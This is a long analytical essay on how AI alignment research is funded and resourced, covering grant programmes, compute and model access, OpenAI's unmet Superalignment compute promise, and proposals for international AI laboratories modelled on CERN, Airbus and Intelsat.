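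The average grant is about £450,000, and the subjects vary widely. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives to design rules for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what sort of model will emerge. A single laboratory would be unlikely to hire all these people, and most of them wouldn't leave their universities.

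Governments, charities and companies share the cost. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. CIFAR, a Canadian research funder, reports up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant has no influence on which projects win, and that outside research is most valuable if today's dominant methods stop working. This is a sensible way for a company to fund ideas its own staff would be unlikely to pursue.

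The drawback of project grants is that researchers have to account for small sums in detail. The institute (AISI) has a separate Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 a project and normally pays a month in arrears, only after a report on milestones, according to AISI's *Grants*. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new nonprofit may struggle to pay salaries in the meantime. Competition also takes up unsuccessful applicants' time. If each of the 740 or so unsuccessful applications took a week to write, together they took about 15 years of work.

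A second round was due to open in summer 2026 but had not opened by August. AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that applications are closed and that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI gives no reason there. The £120 million the Treasury promised in October might pay for another round, but researchers who spent the spring preparing for a summer deadline couldn't have known that.

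The fund has paid for 60 projects as promised, but it has not continued as it said it would. Its successful projects also have no obvious next step, because a group that gets a striking result from £300,000 may need £3 million to try it on a larger model. The funders have said only that they may consider bigger grants in future.

### Many small projects or a few large ones

The Alignment Project's average grant is about $600,000, so Resolution's $160 million could have funded about 265 of them. If Resolution instead supports five independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of solving some important problem, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds, as with the five research teams in the earlier example. A set of 265 independent small projects would match that if each had only a 0.42% chance of success. This is a strong argument for small grants, and it holds up fairly well even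 if each project is unlikely to succeed.

A small project may have no chance of success if the problem needs a team of 20. Two people funded for two years will seldom get from a new theory to experiments on large models. A funder that makes many small grants may also run out of good proposals. To make 265 grants in its first round, the Alignment Project would have had to fund all 101 shortlisted applicants and another 164 whom it had turned down.

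Small projects aren't fully independent, because the same people often advise or select them. Bengio founded LawZero, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and was scientific director of Safeguarded AI, according to DSIT and ARIA. LawZero won one of the Alignment Project's grants. There is no sign that he influenced the award, and few people are qualified to judge such work. But three programmes that share a prominent adviser offer less variety than three with separate advisers. Coefficient Giving has also funded both Resolution and LawZero.

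It is too early to compare the programmes by their results:

| Programme | What it has done | What is still a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Won up to $160 million and combined two research groups | 40–80 staff, and theory that changes how companies train frontier models |
| LawZero | Published a design and a safety argument, and won up to C$300 million | Over 200 staff, a guardrail in wide use, and perhaps a complete new model |
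| Safeguarded AI | Funded theory and industrial projects, and moved £18 million when its assumptions failed | Fast verification of critical software by AI agents |
| Alignment Project | Selected and funded 60 projects | Further grants, and methods that developers can use |

The best evidence for large laboratories and directed programmes comes from telephones, computing and defence, where people could usually tell whether a device worked. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether a method works, which makes it riskier to rely on the judgement of one laboratory director or programme manager. A funder could start with many small grants and give a manager a reserve to enlarge the promising ones quickly. A laboratory would make sense for lines of research that had outgrown a single university group. Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant for outside researchers and could do some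 of this itself.

### The shortage of experienced researchers

Training a senior alignment researcher takes longer than the six weeks in which a new laboratory can raise $160 million. Resolution admits that too few experienced people are available to found and lead new groups, and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring, so its senior researchers will train few newcomers. If it hires 20 senior researchers who would otherwise each have trained one newcomer every two years, the field will have 50 fewer new researchers after five years.

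Hiring by a new laboratory may already have delayed grant-making at the AI Security Institute. The alignment team that ran the institute's Alignment Project lost Irving, Holness-Tofts, Pfau and several others to Resolution, and the fund's second round didn't open. The institute hasn't linked the two events, and money or politics could explain the delay just as well. But choosing among 800 proposals takes people who understand alignment, and a new laboratory wants to hire the same people.

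Moving researchers to Resolution may still be worthwhile. A researcher who spent half the week on grant applications or management could get far more done there, with engineers and AI models to help. If AI soon takes over much of the routine research, a few people with excellent judgement might achieve more together than they would apart. If superintelligence is only three years away, a student who starts a doctorate now will finish too late to help. The lost training matters much more if superintelligence is 20 years away.

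Resolution's founders suggest postdoctoral-style posts for younger people with their own ideas, and say they want to work with organisations that concentrate on training. Coefficient Giving could tie part of the $52 million to training, for example by asking each research director to take on two junior researchers a year. It could also copy the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose investigators stay at their universities and continue to teach. Researchers would then lose some of the daily contact that made Bell Labs productive, so this arrangement suits theorists better than teams that run large experiments.

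## Computing power and access to frontier models

Researchers who run large experiments need chips and models, and frontier developers have far more of both than anyone else. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is about $109 million a day, but much safety research needs only a tiny fraction of that amount.

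### What each kind of research needs

Theory used to need hardly any compute, but theorists are handing more of their work to AI. They pay for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automated research that uses a great many tokens. It originally aimed to raise $100–150 million, and it is preparing to raise at least ten times more if the early work goes well.

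Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens it writes, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A theorist whose agents write 10 million tokens every working day would spend $400 a day, or about $100,000 a year, plus the cost of what the agents read. That is a quarter of the $400,000 a researcher might cost in total. With ten times as many agents, the tokens would cost more than twice as much as the theorist.

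Open-weight models, which anyone can download, suit research that has to look inside a model or change it, such as interpretability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that providers can't later alter or withdraw these models. Anthropic's promise to keep Fable 5.2 available runs only until November 2027, so a five-year programme that relied on it might be unable to repeat its early experiments.

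The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one suggested set-up uses at least 64 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At $30,000 each, 64 chips would cost about $1.9 million. Small teams can rent chips for a few weeks or use a smaller, less capable model. On a general index where the top score was about 63, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40.

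Researchers usually study closed frontier models through the developer's paid service, which is cheap. AISI tests models on simulated cyberattacks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and each attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. The main obstacle is that customers can't inspect a model's internal activity or switch off Fable 5.2's reasoning to see what difference it makes.

| Research | What it needs | Rough cost of the compute |
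|---|---|---|
| Theory | Many queries to a strong model | $100,000 a year per researcher, or $1 million with heavy automation |
| Experiments on open-weight models | The weights, and chips to run them | Up to about $2 million to buy hardware for the largest models |
| Experiments on closed frontier models | A paid account, or the developer's permission to look inside | Around $85 for a long test, but access to the internals isn't on sale |
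| Training a new frontier model | A very large data centre | More than any safety programme has |

### Old models or a new competitor

If an independent programme studies models it can download, its findings may not apply to newer ones. It could train its own frontier model instead, but it may then become another competitor. Even if it promised never to sell the model, someone could still steal the weights.

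At the moment, studying open models looks like the better choice for most programmes, because these models aren't very far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so researchers usually work with models that are further behind than the release-day figure suggests.

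Other measures put open models further behind. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that they trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A May 2026 analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. All these figures compare open models with closed ones already on sale. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

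A slow project makes the lag worse. If researchers spend a year studying a model that is three months behind, their results will describe a model that is 15 months behind. They can reduce this problem by repeating the most important experiments on the newest open model just before they publish.

Falling prices make such repeats affordable. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, but warns that tests are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. At that rate, an experiment that uses $100,000 of tokens today would cost under $8,000 next year with a model of the same ability. The price of the best model falls more slowly. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, which came out about ten weeks earlier. Falling prices therefore help groups that can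 use last year's level of ability much more than those that must study the newest models.

These figures suggest that people outside the companies can do most alignment theory, develop most interpretability methods, and test monitors that look for harmful actions. They will struggle to study behaviour that first appears in the newest models, or to test whether a method still works after a full-scale training run. Anthropic, for example, needed pre-release access to Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity to discover the model's unspoken beliefs.

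The gap could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese developers may fall as much as nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to them and American companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. Chinese companies can also stop publishing weights. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen4-Max in November only as a paid service. A programme that relies on open models depends on the business plans of companies it has no contract with, although it can keep the models it has already downloaded.

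### Public compute

A programme can avoid some of this dependence if a government pays for its compute. LawZero plans a dedicated computing facility in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, as part of the project that Canada and Germany are funding. It has not announced how many chips the facility will have. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, half of LawZero's maximum public funding would pay for about 960 chips running around the clock for five years. That would be enough for serious experiments on the largest open models, but the five-year cost would be about what Anthropic spends on compute in a day.

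A dedicated facility prevents AI companies from cutting off LawZero's compute because they dislike its research, but it leaves LawZero dependent on its government funders. Chips age quickly, so a programme that owns them needs money to replace them, probably within its first decade. Renting avoids these replacement costs but exposes the programme to price rises.

The United States has tried a shared facility, the National AI Research Resource. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, and in January 2024 the National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot, using government computers and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The proposed budget comes to about $433 million a year. Epoch AI gives the same figure for Anthropic's compute spending in 2023, and Anthropic now spends that much every four days. A shared facility also makes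 alignment researchers compete with researchers from every other field that uses AI, and reapply whenever their allocation runs out.

### Credits from companies

AI companies often give researchers credits that can be spent only on the company's own services. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is a large example. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits, according to HM Treasury. If the companies provide the full amount, credits will make up two-thirds of the lab's announced resources.

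Credits for using a company's models are easier to get than cash, because running a model probably costs the company less than the list price. But programmes can't pay salaries with them, and an offer of "up to" a given amount doesn't guarantee that amount. Credits also make it tempting for researchers to choose questions that suit the donor's models.

Relying on credits from a model's developer is riskier when researchers can't switch to another model. A laboratory that uses AI to spot new viruses could probably move to a rival's model within weeks. Researchers who study Claude's faults can't replace Claude, and Anthropic would be paying for results that might embarrass it. These researchers would be safer if an independent fund handed out the credits and they kept enough cash to finish their current experiments at the list price.

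### Access in return for security

Some models aren't on general sale at any price. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass its checks. Resolution expects developers to withhold some of their best models from wide release for long periods and share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. In some cases, the developer may not be the only one deciding who gets access.

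The cost of security favours large organisations. Suppose good security takes five specialists, and every employee costs $400,000 a year. The specialists would add about 8% to the staff costs of a laboratory with 60 people, but 83% to those of a group with six. Small groups could share a secure facility, though this is hard to combine with open research. Resolution would like to share its automation tools with other organisations, but doesn't yet know how to do so while maintaining the security needed for frontier models.

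Governments have much more to bargain with than nonprofits when negotiating access to frontier models. AISI advertises priority access to top models to its recruits and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It can offer developers expertise on national security, and its government can pass laws if they refuse. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has begun to allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. This could let outsiders see much more, but the company can still decide what they see and when they have to leave.

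Before a programme builds years of research on this kind of access, it should have a written right to publish and a long notice period. It should also develop its methods on open models where possible, so that losing access would delay the final tests rather than end the project.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Safety researchers can run short of compute even inside a frontier developer. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date", over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It would need a lot of compute because it planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a huge scale.

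Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. The team relied on the company's ordinary compute budget, which executives revised every quarter, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

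Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. Without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning.

After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the case for this seriously but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may have more influence when they work alongside the people who train the models. But without the team, no group had an obvious claim to the compute.

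That summer, a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024) asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour the promise. OpenAI replied that it would devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. This was a much looser promise, because "safety efforts" could include filtering a chatbot's answers. OpenAI had said from the start that many teams would contribute, but their contributions were to go towards aligning superintelligence.

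The original wording was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of computing a year in July 2023, and that this capacity then tripled each year, about as fast as Epoch AI finds OpenAI's compute spending is growing now.

| What the promise might mean | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Total over four years |
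|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the July 2023 capacity each year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity each year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of the company's current capacity each year | 20 | 540 | 800 |

The most generous reading of the promise would give safety research 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "secured to date" seem to rule out the reading in the bottom row, although many people probably understood the promise that way. Under the other two readings, safety's share of the company's compute falls below 1% by the fourth year. If OpenAI could provide most of the promised compute at the end, nobody could prove that it had broken the promise until July 2027, three years after it disbanded the team.

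### Writing a promise that outsiders can check

A better compute commitment would let an outsider look at the company's records and work out whether it had kept its word. It could differ from OpenAI's promise in these ways:

| Term | OpenAI's promise in 2023 | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% of compute "secured to date" | 22 million chip-hours a quarter (10,000 chips running all the time), rising with the company's total |
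| Hardware | Not stated | The chips used for the company's main training runs, or more hours on older ones |
| Timing | Over four years | A minimum every quarter |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence, with many teams contributing | Listed research areas, excluding product filters and routine testing |
| Control | Executives could refuse requests | The research leader decides, without further approval |
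| Checks | None announced | An outside auditor reads the usage logs and publishes the result |
| Shortfall | No penalty announced | The company pays for the missing hours at market prices |

A company that promises computing power to researchers can exploit a badly chosen unit. It may overprice its chips if the promise is in dollars, and it can provide its oldest chips if the promise is in chip-hours. A percentage of the company's total compute keeps up with growth, but somebody has to know the total, which the company may want to keep secret. An auditor could confirm the percentage without publishing the total.

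Researchers also need some flexibility in when they use their computing time. A team of 25 may not be able to use 10,000 chips well in its first quarter, and a strict quota would encourage it to waste them. The team should be able to save unused chip-hours for a year or so, as long as executives can't delay its work and then take the hours back.

Payments for a company's shortfall in compute should go to an independent fund for outside researchers, so that the money would still support safety research if the company dissolved its own team. The money couldn't buy access to the company's unreleased models, so it would only partly replace the missing compute.

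A company in a close race will probably resist terms like these. If it refuses even a quarterly minimum, researchers should plan experiments they could finish without the promised compute.

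## International laboratories and the CERN model

If companies won't guarantee researchers enough computing power, governments can pool their money and buy it. European states pooled their money in the same way for particle physics in 1954, when twelve of them founded CERN, the laboratory near Geneva. None of them could afford the machines alone, and many of their best physicists were leaving for the United States. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" think Europe is in a similar position in AI.

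### How CERN works

CERN is based on a treaty, so a new minister can't end a country's contribution by leaving it out of a budget. The country has to withdraw formally, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. Each member state sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote. The council decides by simple majority, which Chatham House credits with preventing any single state from abusing its position.

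CERN's member states contribute according to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote out of about 25, the same as Slovakia. Together the members pay roughly €1.4 billion a year, about what Anthropic spends on compute in two weeks.

CERN's staff of about 2,500 build and run the accelerators. Physicists from hundreds of universities design the experiments, come to Geneva to work on them, and take home what they learn. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

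CERN's stable budget matters most when something goes wrong. The council approved CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994. In 2001 CERN discovered that it would cost hundreds of millions of francs more than planned. CERN cut other research and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank, which it could repay from the contributions it expected in later years. The collider started up in 2008. Few project grants would have continued without a result for the 18 years between its approval and 2012, when physicists used it to find the Higgs boson.

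### Conditions that AI lacks

CERN's members share their results easily because they lose little by doing so. The mass of the Higgs boson, for example, has no commercial or military use. A frontier AI model, by contrast, can be worth billions of dollars to whoever has it first, and it can help find flaws in another state's computer networks. If an international laboratory built one, every member would be tempted to copy it for its own companies and intelligence agencies. Publishing the model would also give it to rivals and criminals.

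CERN has no commercial competitor. A physicist who wants to use the biggest collider has to go to Geneva, while an AI researcher can get bigger computers and much better pay at a company. Chatham House expects that an AI laboratory focused on safety would not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for information about them. Not having those systems might also make it harder to recruit. If the laboratory did attract good safety researchers, they might end up further from the companies whose work they need to watch.

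CERN Courier points out that CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans who shared a discipline and included Nobel laureates with friends in the diplomatic service. New organisations would have to include a much wider range of countries and deal with technological nationalism and possible capture by multinational companies. In AI, the two countries with most of the leading developers are each other's main rivals.

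The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in December 1949. Even with CERN's advantages, the twelve founding states needed about four and a half years to negotiate and ratify the treaty, according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*. If an AI treaty took as long, the chance that dangerous AI would arrive before it took effect would be 74% at *h* = 0.3 and 9% at *h* = 0.02, the two rates used earlier.

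An international project can be delayed when its members contribute parts instead of money, as happened at ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France. ITER's members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) contribute mostly components, because each wanted its own industry to learn how to make them. Europe and South Korea, for example, make different sections of the same steel vessel. Some of the first sections didn't match closely enough to weld together, and the repairs took years. ITER was originally supposed to start up in 2016, but a 2024 plan moved the start of research to 2034 and added about €5 billion to the cost.

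An AI laboratory would have less trouble with its hardware. It could buy thousands of identical chips from one company, and Chatham House expects AI infrastructure to grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects did. But every member country would want a data centre and some of the jobs. Splitting the chips among ten countries would make it harder to train one large model, even if all the hardware were compatible.

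### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, traces the phrase to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who floated the idea in public in 2017. People have since attached it to very different plans. The Simon Institute, the Geneva think tank where Kevin Kohler works on technology policy, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label. It found four meanings, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*:

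- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories
- an international safety institute that tests models
- a way to make Europe competitive in computing power
- a joint project to build frontier models

Only the last of these could stop the race, and only if the developers outside it also stopped. A testing institute or a safety laboratory leaves the number of developers unchanged. More computing power for Europe could slow the race or intensify it, depending on who gets to use it.

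RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the proposals into five concepts and suggests judging the value of each with Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy. The forces are the strength of existing rivals, the threat of new ones, the availability of substitutes, the bargaining power of suppliers, and the bargaining power of customers.

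A public laboratory that sold frontier models would have several rich rivals, customers who could easily switch to them, and chip suppliers with plenty of other buyers. A safety laboratory would have few rivals and could give its results away. Its weak point would be its reliance on frontier developers for access to their models, so its value would depend heavily on whether a law or treaty obliged them to provide it. Chatham House thinks an international body might be well placed to arrange such access and compare models from several companies, which no single company can do.

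### The European blueprint

The most detailed European plan is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The proposed institution would aim to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up uses of AI that help society. It would do foundational research, train large models, develop applications such as power grid management, and design hardware. At least a quarter of its spending on compute and staff would go to foundational research, because the think tank expects work with quicker results to crowd it out otherwise.

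#### How the research would work

The research would follow the ARPA model, with some changes. A new programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it to the institution's leaders and independent experts. If they approved it, the director could award grants and choose partners with little interference. Programmes would last five to seven years, and the centre would consider the institution a success even if only about one in ten of them met its goal.

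Some work would need permanent teams in a secure building. Research on defending computer networks may also reveal new ways to attack them, for example, and training a large model takes people who work together for years. The blueprint therefore adds in-house teams, similar to focused research organisations. It also includes systems engineers, an idea taken from Bell Labs, who would follow all the programmes and connect researchers with hospitals, companies and each other. Someone has to bring chip designers and algorithm researchers together, for instance, because a chip designer has little reason to design hardware for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, and nobody wants to develop an algorithm that no chip can run.

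National political representatives would sit on the board but decide only high-level strategy. Two expert boards would advise them, one on whether the institution was keeping to its mission and one on training and releasing models. The centre wants political influence to be visible, and fears a board of scientists would face the same pressure in private.

Hiring might be harder than governance. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, which it blamed on a small administrative team and a shortage of specialists. The centre would have the same legal form as EuroHPC, a joint undertaking, but without EuroHPC's self-imposed restrictions on pay and nationality. A joint undertaking is also quick to set up. EuroHPC started operating ten months after it was proposed, less than a fifth of the time CERN took.

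#### What the money would buy

The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* compares the total with a third of the seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together spend about €25 billion every two weeks in 2026.

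Spending would also continue after the first three years. CERN has used its collider since 2008 and is upgrading it for the 2030s, but the centre estimates that AI chips last four years on average. If two-thirds of the €25 billion went on chips, replacing them would cost about €4 billion a year, three times CERN's annual budget. The centre acknowledges that its initial funding can't sustain the institution and suggests that members commit for at least seven years, as it says CERN's members do.

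The best thing about the plan is that it reserves a quarter of its €30 billion for foundational research. That is €7.5 billion, more than 50 times Resolution's grant. But Europe could spend this money without spending the other €22.5 billion, which would go mainly to activities that companies already pay for. The centre would reply that researchers need to try their methods on large models. Some do, although most can do a lot with open models.

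#### Its effect on the race

The centre says it wants an institution that could one day "responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities" while strengthening Europe's economy from the start. That would make the institution another competitor by design. If it stays several generations behind, as *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts, it will have little effect on how the leaders behave. If it catches up, it will narrow their lead, and in the basic race model a narrower lead makes every competitor less careful.

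The founding members would be EU and nearby countries, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later as partial members with access to less sensitive work. The institution would publish its early models openly, license more dangerous ones to trusted companies, and eventually run the most dangerous ones itself. Members could lose their votes or membership for passing technology to outsiders. These arrangements would not give the United States or China a reason to slow down.

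The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar plan for a wider group of middle-sized economies. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, and argues that middle-sized economies could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their resources. It cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Public AI (2025) likewise proposes an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory with public and private owners.

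Airbus is a more accurate comparison for these projects than CERN, because European governments backed it to compete with Boeing. Airlines gained a second supplier, and a crash of one company's plane didn't endanger people flying on the other's. AI customers would also gain from another supplier, but a new developer could cause a disaster that harmed people far beyond its own customers.

### MAGIC

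The Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is a proposal to replace the competing developers. In the version TIME published in 2023, a single secure facility would do all the world's most advanced AI research. Everyone else would have to stop pursuing AGI, and a worldwide moratorium would bar them from training models with more than a set amount of compute. The vast majority of AI research would fall below that limit and continue as before.

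MAGIC would work very differently from CERN, although its supporters compare the two. It would release only breakthroughs that it had shown to be safe, whereas CERN publishes its results. It would also need a law against rival projects, which CERN has never needed. MAGIC is closer to the laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses, a comparison its supporters also make.

If every capable state joined and obeyed, MAGIC would end the race. Neither the European blueprint nor an Airbus for AI could do this. The laboratory could then spend as long as it needed on safety. MAGIC would also concentrate enormous power in one organisation, so its members would care who ran it. The TIME article says that all signatories would share the benefits, but it doesn't say how they would vote or what would happen to a country that refused to sign.

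The article suggests that the United States and Britain start the project. Stopping their own companies before China had joined would hand China the lead, but if they waited for China, the project might never start. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, also favours merging the frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project, and thinks the idea deserves much more serious study. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* is more pessimistic, and argues that merging existing companies would be far harder than creating a new institution because their chief executives would resist.

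Chips could give some leverage over countries that stay out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that each sensitive item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have one to three. Governments that control those companies could refuse to supply a country that trained forbidden models. This would work less well against a country that had stockpiled chips or learned to make them.

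Belfield suggests building a joint project gradually. The United States and its allies would start with a pilot, increase their investment if it went well, and bring in the remaining projects later. They would negotiate agreements with adversaries only after that. This is more realistic than creating a monopoly in one step, but for several years the joint project would race against the companies it was meant to absorb.

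A limit on compute also has to fall as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train today would take about 10²⁶ in two years. The limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level to keep blocking that model. According to Belfield, governments intend to raise their thresholds over time so that the rules affect only the few largest models. Raising the thresholds keeps the burden on industry small, but it would let through models that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier.

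### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought prefer Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, to CERN as a model. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave the American company Comsat about 61% of the shares and a proportional share of the votes. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and its network covered the globe by 1969. In 1973, when the network was already working, a permanent agreement ended the American majority by tying shares to each member's use of the network and capping any member's vote at 40%.

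Like satellites, and unlike particle physics, AGI would be mainly a commercial technology. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls the satellite consortium Intelsat proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. Allies got a share of the profits and some influence, and the United States got a global network sooner and more cheaply than it could have alone.

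#### Shares and votes

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns the idea into a draft treaty. It has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The last four are there because they are essential to making chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its owners would share the profits like this:

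| Owner | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | In proportion to its share |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | In proportion to their shares |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | For members |
| Countries and companies that invest later | 23% | For countries, but not companies |

The United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If all the shares carried votes, the nine founders would together have 67%, barely enough for a major decision.

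But the companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or about 68%, and could also make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second condition that would prevent this, requiring two-thirds of the founders, or at least six of the nine, to agree as well. The draft treaty leaves that condition out. America's allies should insist on adding it, since without it their votes might have very little influence.

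The founders would also have physical safeguards. Half the project's computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that no country could run the model alone. MacAskill accepts that the United States might reject the switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own share of the chips.

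#### Who would join

An international project would let the United States share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies would get some control over a technology that it might otherwise build without them. They could also threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, or to start a joint AGI project modelled on Airbus. MacAskill accepts that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed superintelligence was near.

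China could join later as an investing member. Countries that stayed out would still receive profits and could buy the project's products, as long as they didn't train forbidden models or attack members. The project would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade with members.

The payments might not persuade many governments at first. Countries in good standing would receive 10% of the project's profit, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. If the project made $100 billion in profit and every country qualified, a country of 10 million people would get about $26 million from the equal share and $6 million from the population share. That money would be welcome, but it is a poor reason to give up an AI industry. If AGI raised the profit to $10 trillion, the same country would get about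 $3.2 billion, a much stronger incentive.

#### Its effect on the race

The project would stop its members' companies from racing each other, because members would have to ban frontier training that the project hadn't approved. This would slow the race between American developers and might let them pause for a few months at the most dangerous point. The effect on China is harder to predict. Some Chinese leaders might accept a share of the profits, but others would see an American-led alliance that planned to control superintelligence and could outvote everybody else, and they might race harder in response.

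The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did Intelsat's members little harm because two satellite networks can operate side by side, but a second AGI project would bring back the race that the first was supposed to prevent.

MacAskill has since become more hesitant about an international AGI project. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI research won't speed up so dramatically once AI can do it, and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to solve alignment. If either turns out to be true, governments would be taking over an industry to prevent a smaller danger than they thought. He also worries about bureaucracy and about putting so much power in one place. Forethought no longer plans to pursue this line of work.

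#### Restricting only the most dangerous abilities

Forethought's differential approach, which MacAskill set out in a follow-up note, would limit the project's monopoly to the most dangerous abilities, above all automating AI research. The draft treaty already narrows the monopoly somewhat by letting members approve large training runs outside the project that don't help automate AI research.

The narrower plan would change outsiders' incentives more than the monopoly would. Forethought argues that a country with access to good AI for medicine, education and forecasting has less reason to build its own industry, and more to lose by disrupting the arrangement. A country could also benefit from its rival having some AI abilities. For example, the United States and China would each be better off if both had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties than if only one did. Companies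 could still make large profits, so they would have less reason to lobby against the plan or cheat.

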